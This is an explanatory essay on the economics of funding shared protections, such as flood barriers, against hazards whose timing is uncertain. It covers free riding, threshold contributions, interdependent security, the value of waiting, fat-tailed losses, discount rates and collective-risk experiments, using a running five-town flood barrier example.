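# Funding Shared Safety Measures Against Hazards of Uncertain Timing

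## What shared protection is and why it tends to be underfunded

A shared safety measure lowers the risk to many parties, whether or not each of them has paid for it. The standard example is a flood barrier. Tsunami warnings and disease surveillance work the same way, and so would a laboratory where competing companies, including AI developers, tested for dangers common to all their products. Such measures can be worth far more than they cost and still go unfunded. Economists have studied the reasons since the mid-twentieth century, mostly under the heading of public goods. Uncertainty about when a hazard will strike makes underfunding worse, because a party can agree that the protection is worth having and still put off paying. But underfunding occurs even without that uncertainty, and is easiest to explain by first leaving timing out.

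### Public goods, club goods and free riding

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that the supplier has no practical way to keep anyone from benefiting. A barrier across a river has both properties because it protects the house of a resident who refused to contribute just as well as the house next door. Economists usually credit the theory to Paul Samuelson, who in 1954 described a good whose consumption by one person leads to "no subtractions from any other individual's consumption of that good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, which quotes this definition, traces the idea back to John Stuart Mill and the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell.

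A non-rival good is a club good if its supplier can exclude people. The Encyclopedia of Law & Economics' *Public Goods & Club Goods* surveys the literature on club goods, including James Buchanan's 1965 article "An Economic Theory of Clubs". A forecasting service that sends flood warnings only to subscribers is a club good, while a siren on the town hall is a public good. This difference affects funding because households have a reason to subscribe if they would otherwise get no warning. Some protections combine features of both. A testing laboratory could restrict its reports to members, but its work would also prevent accidents that hurt non-members.

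Free riding means leaving others to pay for a benefit one will receive anyway. The economist Mancur Olson (1965) built a general theory of groups around it in *The Logic of Collective Action*. Before him, many social scientists had assumed that people with a common interest will act on it, much as individuals act on their personal interests. Olson argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not do so unless somebody coerces them or offers each of them a separate reward for contributing. His definition of a public good requires only that excluding people from it be infeasible or uneconomic, so it includes many protections that a supplier could in principle withhold from people who don't pay.

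Loyalty or conviction might also lead people to contribute. Olson tested this possibility on the national state, the organisation with the strongest claim to loyalty. States can appeal to patriotism, a common culture and the usefulness of law and order, yet no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary contributions instead of taxes. This is good evidence that voluntary payments fall short of what a large group needs, but weaker evidence that they would be close to nothing, because we cannot observe what taxed citizens would have given voluntarily.

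### Five towns and a barrier

Suppose five towns share a river. A flood would cost each town 80 million euros, and a barrier that would protect all five costs 100 million. The towns agree about the danger and agree that the barrier is worth about 53 million to each of them today. This is less than 80 million because the flood will come at some unknown time in the future.

No town will build the barrier alone, because it would pay 100 for protection worth 53 to it. Together, the five towns would get protection worth 267 for 100, a gain of 167. If they split the cost equally, each pays 20 and comes out 33 ahead, so every town prefers this to having no barrier. But each town would do even better if the others paid. If four towns pay 25 each, they come out 28 ahead, and the fifth gets its full 53 for nothing. This can stop the project even when the towns plan ahead and are well governed.

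Olson gives a test for whether one member of a group will provide a public good unaided. Let V be the value of the good to the whole group, C its cost, and F the fraction of the value that goes to that member. The member gains by acting alone if F is greater than C/V. Here F is 0.2 and C/V is 100/267, or about 0.37, so no town gains by acting alone.

If one of the five were a city with twice as much to lose, the barrier would be worth about 107 to it. The city would build the barrier by itself, and the four small towns would pay nothing. Olson called this pattern the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he apologised in a footnote for the word's moral overtones. He called a group with such a member "privileged". He used "latent" for groups so large that nobody notices whether any one member pays, and he thought these would fail without compulsion or side rewards. The five equal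 towns are an "intermediate" group, in which no member will act alone but there are few enough members that the others notice if one refuses to pay. Under his theory, the towns may or may not get their barrier, but they will not get it without some organisation.

### When a payment decides the outcome

The outcome depends heavily on whether towns can buy protection in small amounts. Suppose first that they can, and that each unit of money buys a hundredth of the full protection. A town that spends one unit gets back 0.53 units in benefits, while the five towns together get 2.67. Each unit a town spends therefore leaves it 0.47 worse off, whatever the others do. Each town does best by paying nothing, so five self-interested towns end up with no protection.

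Most large protections, though, have a threshold, a total contribution below which the protection fails or nobody builds it. Whether a contribution is worthwhile then depends on what others pay. A payer is pivotal when its contribution decides whether the total reaches the threshold. Suppose the engineers ask each of the five towns for exactly 20 and will not refund the money if the total falls short. If the other four have paid, the fifth town is pivotal. Its 20 buys a barrier worth 53, and if it refuses, there is no barrier. If only three of the others have paid, its 20 is wasted.

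"Everybody pays" and "nobody pays" are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that no town can do better by changing its own choice alone. Each town now has to judge whether the others will pay. This is a coordination problem, and it can leave the protection unfunded even when no town wants to free ride. Paying 20 for a benefit of 53 is worthwhile only if the chance that the payment decides the outcome is above about 38 per cent. If all four neighbours must also pay and they decide independently, each has to be about 78 per cent likely to do so. Even a town that thinks each neighbour is 70 per cent likely to pay should therefore keep its money.

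Free riding returns if the project can succeed without one of the towns. Suppose the contribution is 25, so that four towns are enough to fund it. Any four towns paying is an equilibrium, because the project fails if one of them withdraws, but every town would prefer to be the one that doesn't pay. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, analysed the general case, in which each member of a group either makes a fixed contribution or does not, and the group gets the good if enough members contribute. They found that having exactly the required number contribute is an equilibrium, whether or not contributors get their money back when the project fails. The theory does not determine who the contributors will be. *Reciprocity and Participation Problem* gives the example of a boss who emails staff because exactly two of them must volunteer as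 union representatives. Volunteering is useful only if exactly one other person does so, and the recipient hesitates because they don't know how many others will.

If the towns can give any amount, even more outcomes are possible. Every division of the 100 in which no town gives more than 53 is stable, including the one where two towns pay 50 each and three pay nothing. With a threshold, the towns are no longer certain to fail, but they can still disagree over how much each should pay. *Cooperation Versus Free-Riding in a Threshold Public Goods Setting* (2003) describes a classroom exercise with such a threshold and notes that refusing to pay is no longer always the best choice, though the incentive to free ride remains. Refunds help somewhat. Palfrey and Rosenthal also looked at equilibria in which each player contributes with a certain probability. For each one without refunds, they found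 a counterpart with refunds in which the expected number of contributors is higher. Pledges that fall due only if enough others pledge build on that advantage.

### How contributions combine

So far the towns have been paying into a common fund, where one town's money is as good as another's, but some protections combine separate efforts differently. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer classified protections by how those efforts combine, and different parties are tempted to shirk in each case. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the scheme with a city's defences. The city's safety may depend on the total work put into a wall (total effort), on the wall's lowest point, where attackers come over (weakest link), or on the highest of several walls (best shot).

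Pumps that drain a shared basin are a case of summing, because only their total capacity matters. In Varian's model, a party with a stake v in the system's survival adds effort until the extra safety, multiplied by v, no longer covers the cost of the extra effort. This is too little for the group, which would want effort to continue until the extra safety, multiplied by the sum of *everyone's* stakes, no longer covered the cost. The party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the pumping and the rest ride free, unless their ratios are identical. Adding more identical parties leaves the total effort unchanged, while the amount that would be best for the group keeps rising. A party can also gain by moving first, because visibly committing to do nothing may leave another with no better option than to do the work. Varian's model assumes that parties respond only to their own costs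 and benefits, so free riding in it is more complete than one would expect among real neighbours.

A ring dyke works differently if each town maintains its own stretch, because water comes in wherever the dyke is lowest. A town that skimps floods itself along with its neighbours, so it gains little by shirking. But no town has a reason to build higher than the lowest stretch it expects elsewhere, so every common height from zero up to some maximum is an equilibrium. The town with the least to gain per unit of cost determines that maximum. If the towns are identical, the maximum is also the best height for the group, and Varian shows that they will reach it if they build in turn and can watch each other. If the towns differ, the poorest or least worried one limits protection for all of them, and the others might do well to pay for its stretch.

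Flood forecasting is close to a best-shot good. If five towns each develop a forecast, they will all use the most accurate one, and the work on the other four is wasted. It is usually most efficient for only the town that can produce a forecast most cheaply to do so. The other towns are then tempted to pay nothing. In a sense they are right not to duplicate the work, but the town that makes the forecast has no reason to consider its neighbours' benefit when it decides how good the forecast should be.

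Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected free riding to be least in weakest-link situations and greatest in best-shot ones. Their experiments, in which players moved one after another, strongly confirmed this. They offered it as one explanation of why people free ride far less than the older theory predicts, since some of the goods in question may not have been simple sums of contributions. In Varian's model, a single party provides the whole good in both the best-shot and sum cases, so the ranking depends partly on the model. Pure weakest-link and best-shot goods are extremes, and *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) fills in the range between them with "weaker link" and "better shot" goods, where the lowest or highest effort counts for more than the others without deciding everything.

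### When a neighbour's carelessness undoes one's own care

In all of these cases the parties contribute to one common protection. In many others, each party buys its own protection but is still exposed to danger that spreads from the rest. The main example in *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) is airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but it also carries bags transferred from other airlines, which with few exceptions it had no time to examine. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 began its journey in Malta and changed planes in Frankfurt and London, where nobody inspected the bag containing it.

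Their model has two identical parties. Without protection, a party suffers a loss L from a danger arising on its own premises with probability p. Protection costs c and removes that danger completely. It does nothing about a danger that arises with an unprotected neighbour and spreads, which happens with probability q. If the neighbour is protected, the calculation is the one a party would make in isolation: protection saves an expected pL, so it is worth buying if

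c < pL.

If the neighbour is not protected, the party buys protection only if

c < pL(1 − q).

The factor (1 − q) is there because a plane can be lost only once. In a fraction q of cases, the neighbour's bomb destroys the plane anyway, and the money an airline spent on screening its own bags has saved nothing. Screening is therefore worth less to an airline when the risk from its neighbours is higher.

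Kunreuther and Heal work an example with p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1000 and c = 185. Protection is worth 200 to a party whose neighbour is protected, which is more than its price of 185, but only 180 to a party whose neighbour is unprotected. The expected cost to one party, including the price of protection and the losses, is as follows.

| | Neighbour invests | Neighbour does not invest |
|---|---|---|
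| Party invests | 185 | 285 |
| Party does not invest | 200 | 280 |

Reading down each column shows a party's best reply to its neighbour's choice. If the neighbour invests, investing is better (185 against 200), and if the neighbour does not, not investing is better (280 against 285). Both outcomes in which the parties make the same choice are therefore stable, even though each party is 95 worse off when neither invests. Two parties who would gladly invest if they trusted each other to do so can stay unprotected indefinitely, without either taking advantage of the other. If they once reach the better outcome, neither has a reason to leave it. Wharton Magazine's *At Risk* makes the same point about an apartment house, where nobody has an incentive to dismantle the sprinklers once every flat has them.

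If the price of protection, c, is 250, the same model produces a conflict between private and common interest. Protection can save its buyer at most 200, so neither party invests, whatever the other does. Yet both would be better off paying 250 each than losing 280 each, as they do when neither pays. Kunreuther and Heal call this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off. It has the same structure as the example of the barrier sold by the hundredth.

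The number of parties also affects whether each will invest, and how much depends on the way the danger spreads. A bag can blow up only one plane, so adding airlines makes little difference. With ten airlines and the same figures, an airline whose rivals are all unprotected will still invest at any price below about 181. A computer virus, however, can infect every machine on a network. With the same figures, Kunreuther and Heal's formula for networks gives a limit of about 77 for ten computers. The limit falls towards zero as the network grows, so protection is worth almost nothing to one user of a large network if the others are all unprotected.

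With a disease that people catch only from each other, however, a neighbour's vaccination makes one's own less necessary. If everyone else in a town is vaccinated, the last person can safely skip vaccination. Kunreuther and Heal include this case to show that the incentive to follow the neighbours' example depends on the hazard.

### Free riders and honest doubters

Suppose that one of the five towns declines to pay its 20. It may be free riding, valuing the barrier at 53 like the others but expecting them to go ahead without it. It may sincerely think a flood so unlikely or so remote that the barrier is worth less than 20 to it. Or it may accept the danger in full but doubt the barrier. If it thinks the barrier has less than a three-in-eight chance of holding, it will also value it below 20. The other towns cannot tell from the refusal alone which reason applies.

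Olson's argument concerns only the free rider. He stated explicitly that his conclusions hold even when a group agrees unanimously on its goal and how to reach it, and he mentioned disagreement only in passing, as something that would make the organiser's task even harder. A doubter may even be right to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that a measure costing more than it is worth to a group is not a collective good for that group. If the barrier would not hold, the town that refused to pay was the only one that judged correctly.

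A town's conduct sometimes shows why it won't contribute. A free rider will pay once it believes that the barrier depends on its contribution, but a town that doubts the danger or the barrier still won't. A town that doubts the danger is also unlikely to spend much on its own defences, whereas one that doubts only the barrier may be raising its own river wall. A town's stated reasons are much weaker evidence. If the towns divide the cost according to how much each claims to benefit, each can cut its bill by claiming to benefit less, and it is more respectable to profess doubt about the flood than to admit wanting the neighbours to pay. A town may also have both motives. It may honestly value the barrier at 30, well below its neighbours' estimate, but announce a figure of 10, and the neighbours can't easily tell how much of the gap between their estimate and the announced figure is sincere.

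## How a disputed date changes what each party will pay

A flood would cost a town 80 million euros. The barrier is worth less than that to the town, and the later the town expects the flood, the less the barrier is worth to it. Towns that agree on everything else can therefore value the same barrier very differently.

### The value of protection when the date is unknown

Let L be the loss from a flood and λ the hazard rate, the chance per year that the flood strikes, given that it has not struck yet. If λ stays constant at 0.1, the average wait is ten years. Let r be the discount rate, which measures how much less a loss counts for each year it is delayed. At 5 per cent, a loss of 100 one year from now counts as about 95 today.

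The chance that no flood has come by year t is e^(−λt). The chance that it comes in a short interval dt just after t is therefore λe^(−λt) dt, and a loss of L at that moment counts as Le^(−rt) today. Adding up over all possible dates gives the present value of avoiding the flood:

∫₀^∞ L·e^(−rt)·λe^(−λt) dt = Lλ/(λ + r).

This example covers one flood and assumes the barrier stands from today and always holds. With L = 80 and r = 0.05, a town that expects a flood about once in 10 years values the barrier at 53.3, while a town that expects one about once in 100 years values it at 13.3. The barrier is worth 267 to all five towns together if they all expect a flood once in 10 years, and 67 if they all expect one once in 100 years. It costs 100, so it is worth building under the first estimate but not the second. The towns break even if they all expect a flood once in 60 years.

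A town will pay less if it believes the hazard rate is low, but not knowing the date is no reason in itself to pay less. Avoiding a flood would be worth about 53 million to each town if it were expected in ten years on average, but only 49 million if it were certain to come in exactly ten years. The uncertain flood is worth more to avoid because coming early would raise its present cost by more than coming equally late would lower it. The difference is much larger for a remote danger. Avoiding a flood that comes once in 100 years on average, and might come tomorrow, would be worth 13.3 million, compared with about half a million for one exactly 100 years away.

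Beliefs about flood risk differ widely among people who live by the water. Bakkensen and Barrage (2017), in *Flood Risk Belief Heterogeneity and Coastal Home Price Dynamics*, report a door-to-door survey in Rhode Island which found that respondents significantly underestimated flood risk. According to Pacific Standard's *If Americans Keep Ignoring Flood Risk, We Could Face a Housing-Market Crash*, 40 per cent of the respondents in flood zones were "not at all" worried about flooding in the next ten years. The average property in the sample would have a one-in-seven chance of flooding each year, but only after the sea had risen by a foot, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

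The survey also found that less worried people are more likely to choose to live on the coast. A coastal barrier would therefore depend on the people least inclined to pay for it. Much of their doubt is probably sincere, because they have put their own money into coastal homes. *Going Underwater?*, the later journal version of the study, estimates that coastal homes in its benchmark area sell for 6 to 13 per cent more than their fundamental value.

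### Two worried towns and three doubters

Suppose two of the five towns expect a flood once in 10 years, and the other three expect one once in 100 years. Together they value the barrier at 2 × 53.3 + 3 × 13.3, or 147. This is more than the cost of 100, so some division of the bill would leave every town better off by its own estimate. Equal shares of 20 would not, because each of the three doubting towns would pay 20 for something it values at 13.3. If the doubting towns turn out to be right about the river, the barrier will have cost more than it was worth.

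The two worried towns could each pay 50 and still come out 3.3 ahead, but a cost overrun of 7 per cent would make the barrier a loss for them as well.

Charging each town in proportion to how much it values the barrier looks fairer. The worried towns would pay 36.4 each and the doubters 9.1 each, and all five would gain. But a town can still cut its bill by understating its benefit. If one worried town claims to expect a flood only once in 100 years, its bill falls from 36.4 to 12.5 and its gain rises from 17 to about 41, while the other worried town's bill rises to 50. If both worried towns do this, the claimed values add up to only 67, which is less than the barrier costs, so the towns don't build it even though it is worth 147 to them.

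A worried town therefore does best to feign doubt if it expects the other to be honest, and otherwise to be honest itself. Towns with real doubts are also tempted to exaggerate them, since a town that claims to see no danger at all pays nothing. These claims are hard to challenge when the date is disputed. A town can't easily deny that it lies beside a river, but nobody can prove that it privately expects a flood within ten years. Contracts can sometimes make use of the disagreement by tying a town's payment to what later happens.

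### The value of waiting

A town may also be unsure of the hazard rate and want to know more before it pays. Economists have studied when waiting makes sense since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry published a similar result. They asked whether to develop a tract of wild land. Development cannot be undone, whereas someone who preserves the land for now can still develop it later if what they learn favors doing so. In Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, the irreversible step is a firm's spending on a factory, and a firm that waits keeps its money until it knows more about prices.

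Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that both lines of work measure the value of waiting. This is the expected payoff from choosing after the facts are known, minus the payoff from the best choice based on present expectations. It is never negative, but it is positive only if the decision maker learns something by waiting that could change the decision.

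The theory can support acting early as well as waiting. Arrow and Fisher used it to argue for restricting a harmful activity, whereas a town that declines to pay for a barrier uses it to argue for leaving a danger in place. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, explains that irreversibility can be a reason to wait, because money spent on protection cannot be recovered, and a reason to act, because some damage cannot be repaired.

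Both considerations apply to the barrier. Suppose now that all five towns share the same uncertainty and give even odds to hazard rates of 0.1 and 0.01. The barrier is worth the average of 267 and 67, which is 166.7, so building it today gains the group 66.7. Alternatively, the towns could wait t years for a survey that reveals the true rate, and build only if the rate is 0.1. There is a one-in-two chance of this, and building then gains them 166.7, provided that the flood hasn't already come. Waiting is therefore worth

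½ × 166.7 × e^(−(0.1 + 0.05)t) = 83.3·e^(−0.15t).

If the answer came instantly, the towns would be 16.7 better off getting it before they built, because it would spare them an even chance of spending 100 on protection worth 67. But the value of waiting falls by about 14 per cent a year, mostly because the flood may come first. Waiting is better only if the answer arrives within about 1.5 years. If it takes five years, waiting is worth 39, compared with 66.7 for building at once.

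Pindyck works through a similar case, in which a government can spend $2 billion to end the emission of a pollutant. The expected benefit is $2.5 billion, so a conventional calculation favours acting immediately. But he finds that waiting ten years to learn how much harm the pollutant does is better by $87 million. If the pollutant decays half as fast, so that the damage lasts longer, acting now is better by $162 million. With the original decay rate and a wider range of possible harm with the same average, the advantage of waiting grows to $506 million.

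A worse worst case favours waiting if the average loss stays the same. According to Pindyck, this is because someone who pays early regrets it only if the harm turns out to be small, so only that outcome affects the value of waiting. He calls this a "good news principle". But if the towns learned that the flood would do more damage than they had thought, and nothing else changed, the average loss would rise and they would have less reason to wait.

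The towns can learn about the hazard rate from a survey or by watching the river, since each year without a flood makes the lower rate more likely. But if they start from even odds, they would need about 18 such years in a row to conclude that the barrier was not worth building. If the true rate were 0.1, there would be an 83 per cent chance of a flood in that time. A town that plans to "wait and see" without saying what evidence it will look at will therefore probably learn about the rate only when a flood happens.

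### Protection that takes years to build

A barrier also takes time to build, which lowers its value if the danger is already present, because the flood may strike during construction. For towns that expect a flood once in 10 years, a five-year building period cuts the barrier's value to the group from 267 to 126.

The effect is different if the danger lies entirely in the future. Suppose the river cannot flood the towns for another 15 years, until the sea has risen, and the hazard rate will then be 0.1. The barrier takes ten years to build, and the towns pay when work starts. The best time to start is year 5, so that the barrier is ready just as the danger begins. Discounted to year 5 over the ten years of construction, the barrier is worth 162 to the group, and the towns gain 62.

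Starting a year too early would cost the group about 5, mainly in interest. Starting a year too late would cost it about 18, because the flood might come before the barrier was finished. Towns that are unsure of the date should therefore lean towards starting early. A group can also delay a worthwhile measure until it is no longer worth paying for. By year 10 the barrier is worth slightly less than it costs, so the towns would be right not to start it.

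Everyone in this example agrees that there will be no danger for many years, but they still have to pay in year 5. If some towns expect the danger to begin in year 25 instead of year 15, the group has to settle the dispute 20 years before the date those towns expect. The argument and the engineers' design work both have to fit into the five years before payment is due.

### Who pays for the survey?

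The value of waiting depends on learning something new. According to an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, uncertainty and irreversibility change the usual decision rule only if there is also an opportunity to gather new information.

Gathering evidence about the date is also a shared measure. In the example with even odds, a survey that takes one year is worth about 5 to the five towns together, because waiting for it is worth 71.7 and building at once is worth 66.7. If the survey costs 4, the group should commission it, but no town will do so alone because each town's share of the benefit is only about 1. Each can truthfully say that it would like to know more before paying for the barrier, and still leave the survey to its neighbours. If every town does this, they will have neither the survey results nor the barrier.

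Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, analysed a general form of this problem. Several players repeatedly choose between a familiar option and an untested one. Each can learn from what the others try, so information is a public good and players are tempted to let others do the experimenting. But a player who expects others to experiment later also has a reason to do more now, because early results lead the others to produce theirs sooner. For example, a town that pays for a rough survey may prompt its neighbours to fund a better one.

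*Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021) tested a version of this problem with real players. Their behaviour was consistent with strategic free riding, but the theory did not predict everything they did. Some players, whom the paper calls "lonely pioneers", experimented while others did not. So the survey may still get done, but a group cannot know in advance whether it will have a pioneer.

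### Losses with no clear upper limit

In the examples so far, every flood costs a town 80 million. Suppose instead that one flood in ten costs 800 million and the rest still cost 80 million. The average loss per flood is then 152 million, and a town that expects a flood only once in 100 years values full protection at about 25 million. That is more than its share of 20 million, so it should pay even though its estimate of the date has not changed.

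The economist Martin Weitzman argued that extreme losses can dominate the calculation when the probability distribution has a fat tail, which he defined as one where the chance of an extreme outcome falls more slowly than exponentially as the outcome gets more extreme. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how limited knowledge produces such tails. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, anyone who estimates its spread from a finite number of observations must allow for the possibility that the true spread is much larger than the estimate. This gives the forecast a fat tail, however many observations there are.

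Weitzman's "dismal theorem" relies on the standard assumption that an extra unit of consumption matters more to people the less they have. In his model, as the scale of a disaster grows, its probability shrinks only as a power of the scale, while the value of an extra unit to the survivors grows exponentially. The product of the two has no upper limit, so in principle society should give up almost anything today to secure a little more consumption after a catastrophe.

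To get a finite answer, he set a minimum level of consumption, based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. The answer depends heavily on that minimum, which nobody knows. His main example was climate change. He put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5 per cent, and above 20°C at about 1 per cent, but called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His fuller reply, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), shows that one of these conditions, that losing all consumption is infinitely bad, implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it will hit. Nordhaus considers this unrealistic, since societies tolerate tiny risks when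 removing them is ruinously expensive. He also argues that physical evidence can rule out the most extreme outcomes. From ice cores covering 400,000 years, he derives an upper limit of about 12°C for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, and a firm limit of this kind is enough to stop the theorem from applying.

Nordhaus then looked for fat tails in economic history, using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Severe declines were common, but he concluded that their tail was too thin for the theorem to apply unless people were far more averse to risk than economists normally find. This evidence is weaker than his argument about limits. The tail looked fatter among the very worst declines, where there were few observations, and wars and slumps that countries survived are weak evidence about a catastrophe unlike any of them. Nordhaus also applied the power law to consumption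 itself, while Weitzman applied it to the logarithm of consumption, which makes near-total collapse much more likely.

Nordhaus points out that the theorem describes how bad the future might be, not how much any measure would improve it. A possible catastrophe is therefore a reason to pay for protection only if the protection would work in that catastrophe. If the barrier cannot hold back the one flood in ten that costs 800 million, it is worth 12 million to a doubting town instead of 25 million, which is less than in the original example.

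Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to its technical form. Without the infinities, those ideas are hard to dismiss. Someone who leaves rare extreme losses out of the calculation is assuming, often without evidence, that they don't matter.

### Which discount rate?

The discount rate affects doubters much more than it affects the worried, because doubters expect the loss to come later. The table shows the barrier's combined value to all five towns, using the original loss of 80 million per town.

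| Expected flood | r = 1% | r = 3% | r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 364 | 308 | 267 |
| Once in 100 years | 200 | 100 | 67 |

If the discount rate is below 3 per cent, the barrier is worth its cost of 100 under either estimate of the hazard rate, so the towns do not need to agree on the date. Above 30 per cent, it is not worth building even for towns that expect a flood once in 10 years. The dispute about the hazard rate affects the decision only when the discount rate is between these limits.

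Other parties can also mistake a high discount rate for doubt about the hazard. A town that expects a flood once in 10 years but discounts the future at 50 per cent, perhaps because it is close to bankruptcy, values the barrier at 13.3, the same as a doubter who discounts at 5 per cent. Better evidence about the river will not persuade the town to pay, but a loan might.

Economists often calculate the discount rate for public projects with the Ramsey formula, r = δ + ηg. Here δ is the rate at which people discount the future merely because it is the future, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people grow richer. If δ is 1 per cent, g is 2 per cent and η is 2, the discount rate is 5 per cent.

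The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, set δ close to zero. The argument for this is that a loss is no less serious when it falls on people who live later. Nordhaus objected that the resulting discount rate was far below what capital earns on the market. Money spent on a barrier cannot earn that return, and a town that invested it instead might be better able to pay for the damage. *Discounting Nordhaus* counters that taking the rate from market returns amounts to adopting the preferences of the people who own the capital.

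Lowering δ does not always settle the towns' dispute. In the example, it cuts the discount rate from 5 to 4 per cent, and the doubters would still refuse. Reaching 3 per cent would also require a lower η or slower growth. Weitzman thought the debate over δ missed the larger issue. His version of the formula subtracts a further term for uncertainty about growth. This term is tiny if the amount of uncertainty is known, but if it has to be estimated, the term can outweigh everything else in the formula.

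### When a town is right to decline

A party can accept that a danger is real and still have good reasons not to pay yet. Protection is often a sunk cost; a barrier, for example, has no resale value. The economist Charles Sims notes that in environmental policy, reluctance to sink costs often affects the best policy more than fear of irreversible damage does. Waiting can also make protection cheaper. But if the hazard rate is known to be 0.1, a year's delay costs the five towns about 25 million, so the barrier's price would have to fall by a quarter in that year to make up for it.

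The towns have a much stronger case for declining when they don't know which protection will work. Suppose they are sure that a flood comes once in 10 years, but a barrier and an upstream reservoir are equally likely to be the right defence, and the other would be useless. Each costs 100. Building both now produces a net gain of 67 for the group. Waiting t years to learn which is right, and then building only that one, produces a gain of 167·e^(−0.15t), which is more than 67 for waits of up to about six years. The option of building one now and adding the other if necessary does not change that limit. Doubt about the date justified a wait of only 1.5 years. A premature measure can also use up money and goodwill that a better one will need, which this calculation leaves out.

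These are good reasons, and someone who doesn't want to pay can give them too. *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (Exley, 2015) reports a laboratory study which found that people use risk as an excuse not to give. Participants judged risky payoffs for themselves and for a charity, both in choices that traded their own money against the charity's and in choices that did not. Comparing the two kinds of choice shows how much of their caution came from the risk and how much from wanting to keep the money.

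A town is justified in waiting if a single owner of all five towns, who would pay the whole cost and bear the whole loss, would also wait. That owner would pay for a survey and wait only if they expected it to give an answer that could change the decision, and to give it before the delay did more harm than the answer was worth. If the owner would build today but a town wants to wait, the town is either counting on its neighbours or using different figures for the danger, the measure or the discount rate.

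The town's neighbours can find out more by asking it for a conditional promise. The town would pay its share of the survey and promise now to pay 20 for the barrier if the surveyors estimate the flood risk to be above the break-even rate of once in 60 years. A town that is really waiting for the answer has little reason to refuse, and neither does one that sincerely doubts the danger, because it expects the survey to confirm its view and never to have to pay for the barrier. But a town that privately expects the flood within ten years, and is feigning doubt to save money, would be agreeing to pay the bill it hoped to avoid. Refusal does not prove bad faith, because a town may distrust the surveyors, but it can then say whose findings it would accept.

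## What experiments show about paying under uncertainty

The calculations for the five towns assume that each town works out what a payment is worth to it and acts accordingly. To see what people actually do, researchers have given volunteers real money, told them they may lose it, and let them decide how much to pay towards preventing the loss. The researchers choose the size of the loss, the cost of preventing it and the deadline, so they can make one of these uncertain and hold the others fixed.

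### The collective-risk dilemma

Many of these experiments use a version of the collective-risk dilemma, a game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008. Six players start with 40 euros each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account, then sees what the others gave. If the account holds at least 120 euros after the tenth round, the players keep their remaining money. If it holds less, they lose that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version. Nobody gets contributions back in either case.

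The target is half of the group's money, so an equal share is 20 euros, or 2 per round. A player who pays that share in a successful group keeps 20 euros. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps 4 euros on average when the risk is 90 per cent, 20 when it is 50 per cent, and 36 when it is 10 per cent. Reaching the target therefore raises average earnings only at the highest risk. It makes no difference at 50 per cent, and at 10 per cent the group earns more on average by paying nothing.

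*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that most groups missed the target, and that only about half reached it even when the risk was 90 per cent. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that contributions rose when the risk was high, but that most groups fell short by a small margin. This is the worst way to fail, because the players have paid almost the full amount and still face the loss.

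The narrow misses suggest poor coordination more than indifference. If a player with 22 euros left in the last round pays 2 and this completes the target, the player keeps 20 instead of an expected 2.20. If the payment is unnecessary or too small, it costs at most 2. Paying is therefore worthwhile if it has at least a one-in-nine chance of deciding the outcome. Players who left the last instalment to others were taking a bad gamble, even if they cared only about their own money.

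### Uncertain losses and uncertain targets

In Milinski's game, everyone knows how much money will prevent the loss. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) compared groups that knew the amount needed with groups that did not. The players were 400 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at 1 euro each. Every chip returned 5 cents to each member of the group, and every member lost 15 euros unless the group bought at least 150 chips. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

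An equal share of the 150 chips is ten cheap ones and five expensive ones, for a total of 6 euros. If the other nine players buy their shares, someone who buys nothing saves 6 euros but causes a loss of 15. The towns faced the same coordination problem when the engineers asked each for exactly 20 million. Making the loss uncertain, from 10 to 20 euros, should not change much because the average is still 15.

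Making the threshold uncertain changes the players' incentives. Suppose it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Within that range, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to its buyer. With the 5-cent return, the buyer gets 20 cents for a chip that costs 1 euro, while the ten players together get 2 euros. The group should therefore buy all 200 chips, but each player does best to leave the expensive ones to others. The towns on the river face the same problem when engineers can't tell them how high the barrier has to be.

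The results closely matched the theory. When the threshold was known, eight of ten groups prevented the loss, and in each of the other two, one player bought far fewer chips than promised. When the loss was uncertain, all ten groups succeeded. When the threshold was uncertain, nine of ten groups had no chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7 per cent chance. The difference between known and uncertain thresholds was statistically significant, while uncertainty about the loss had no significant effect.

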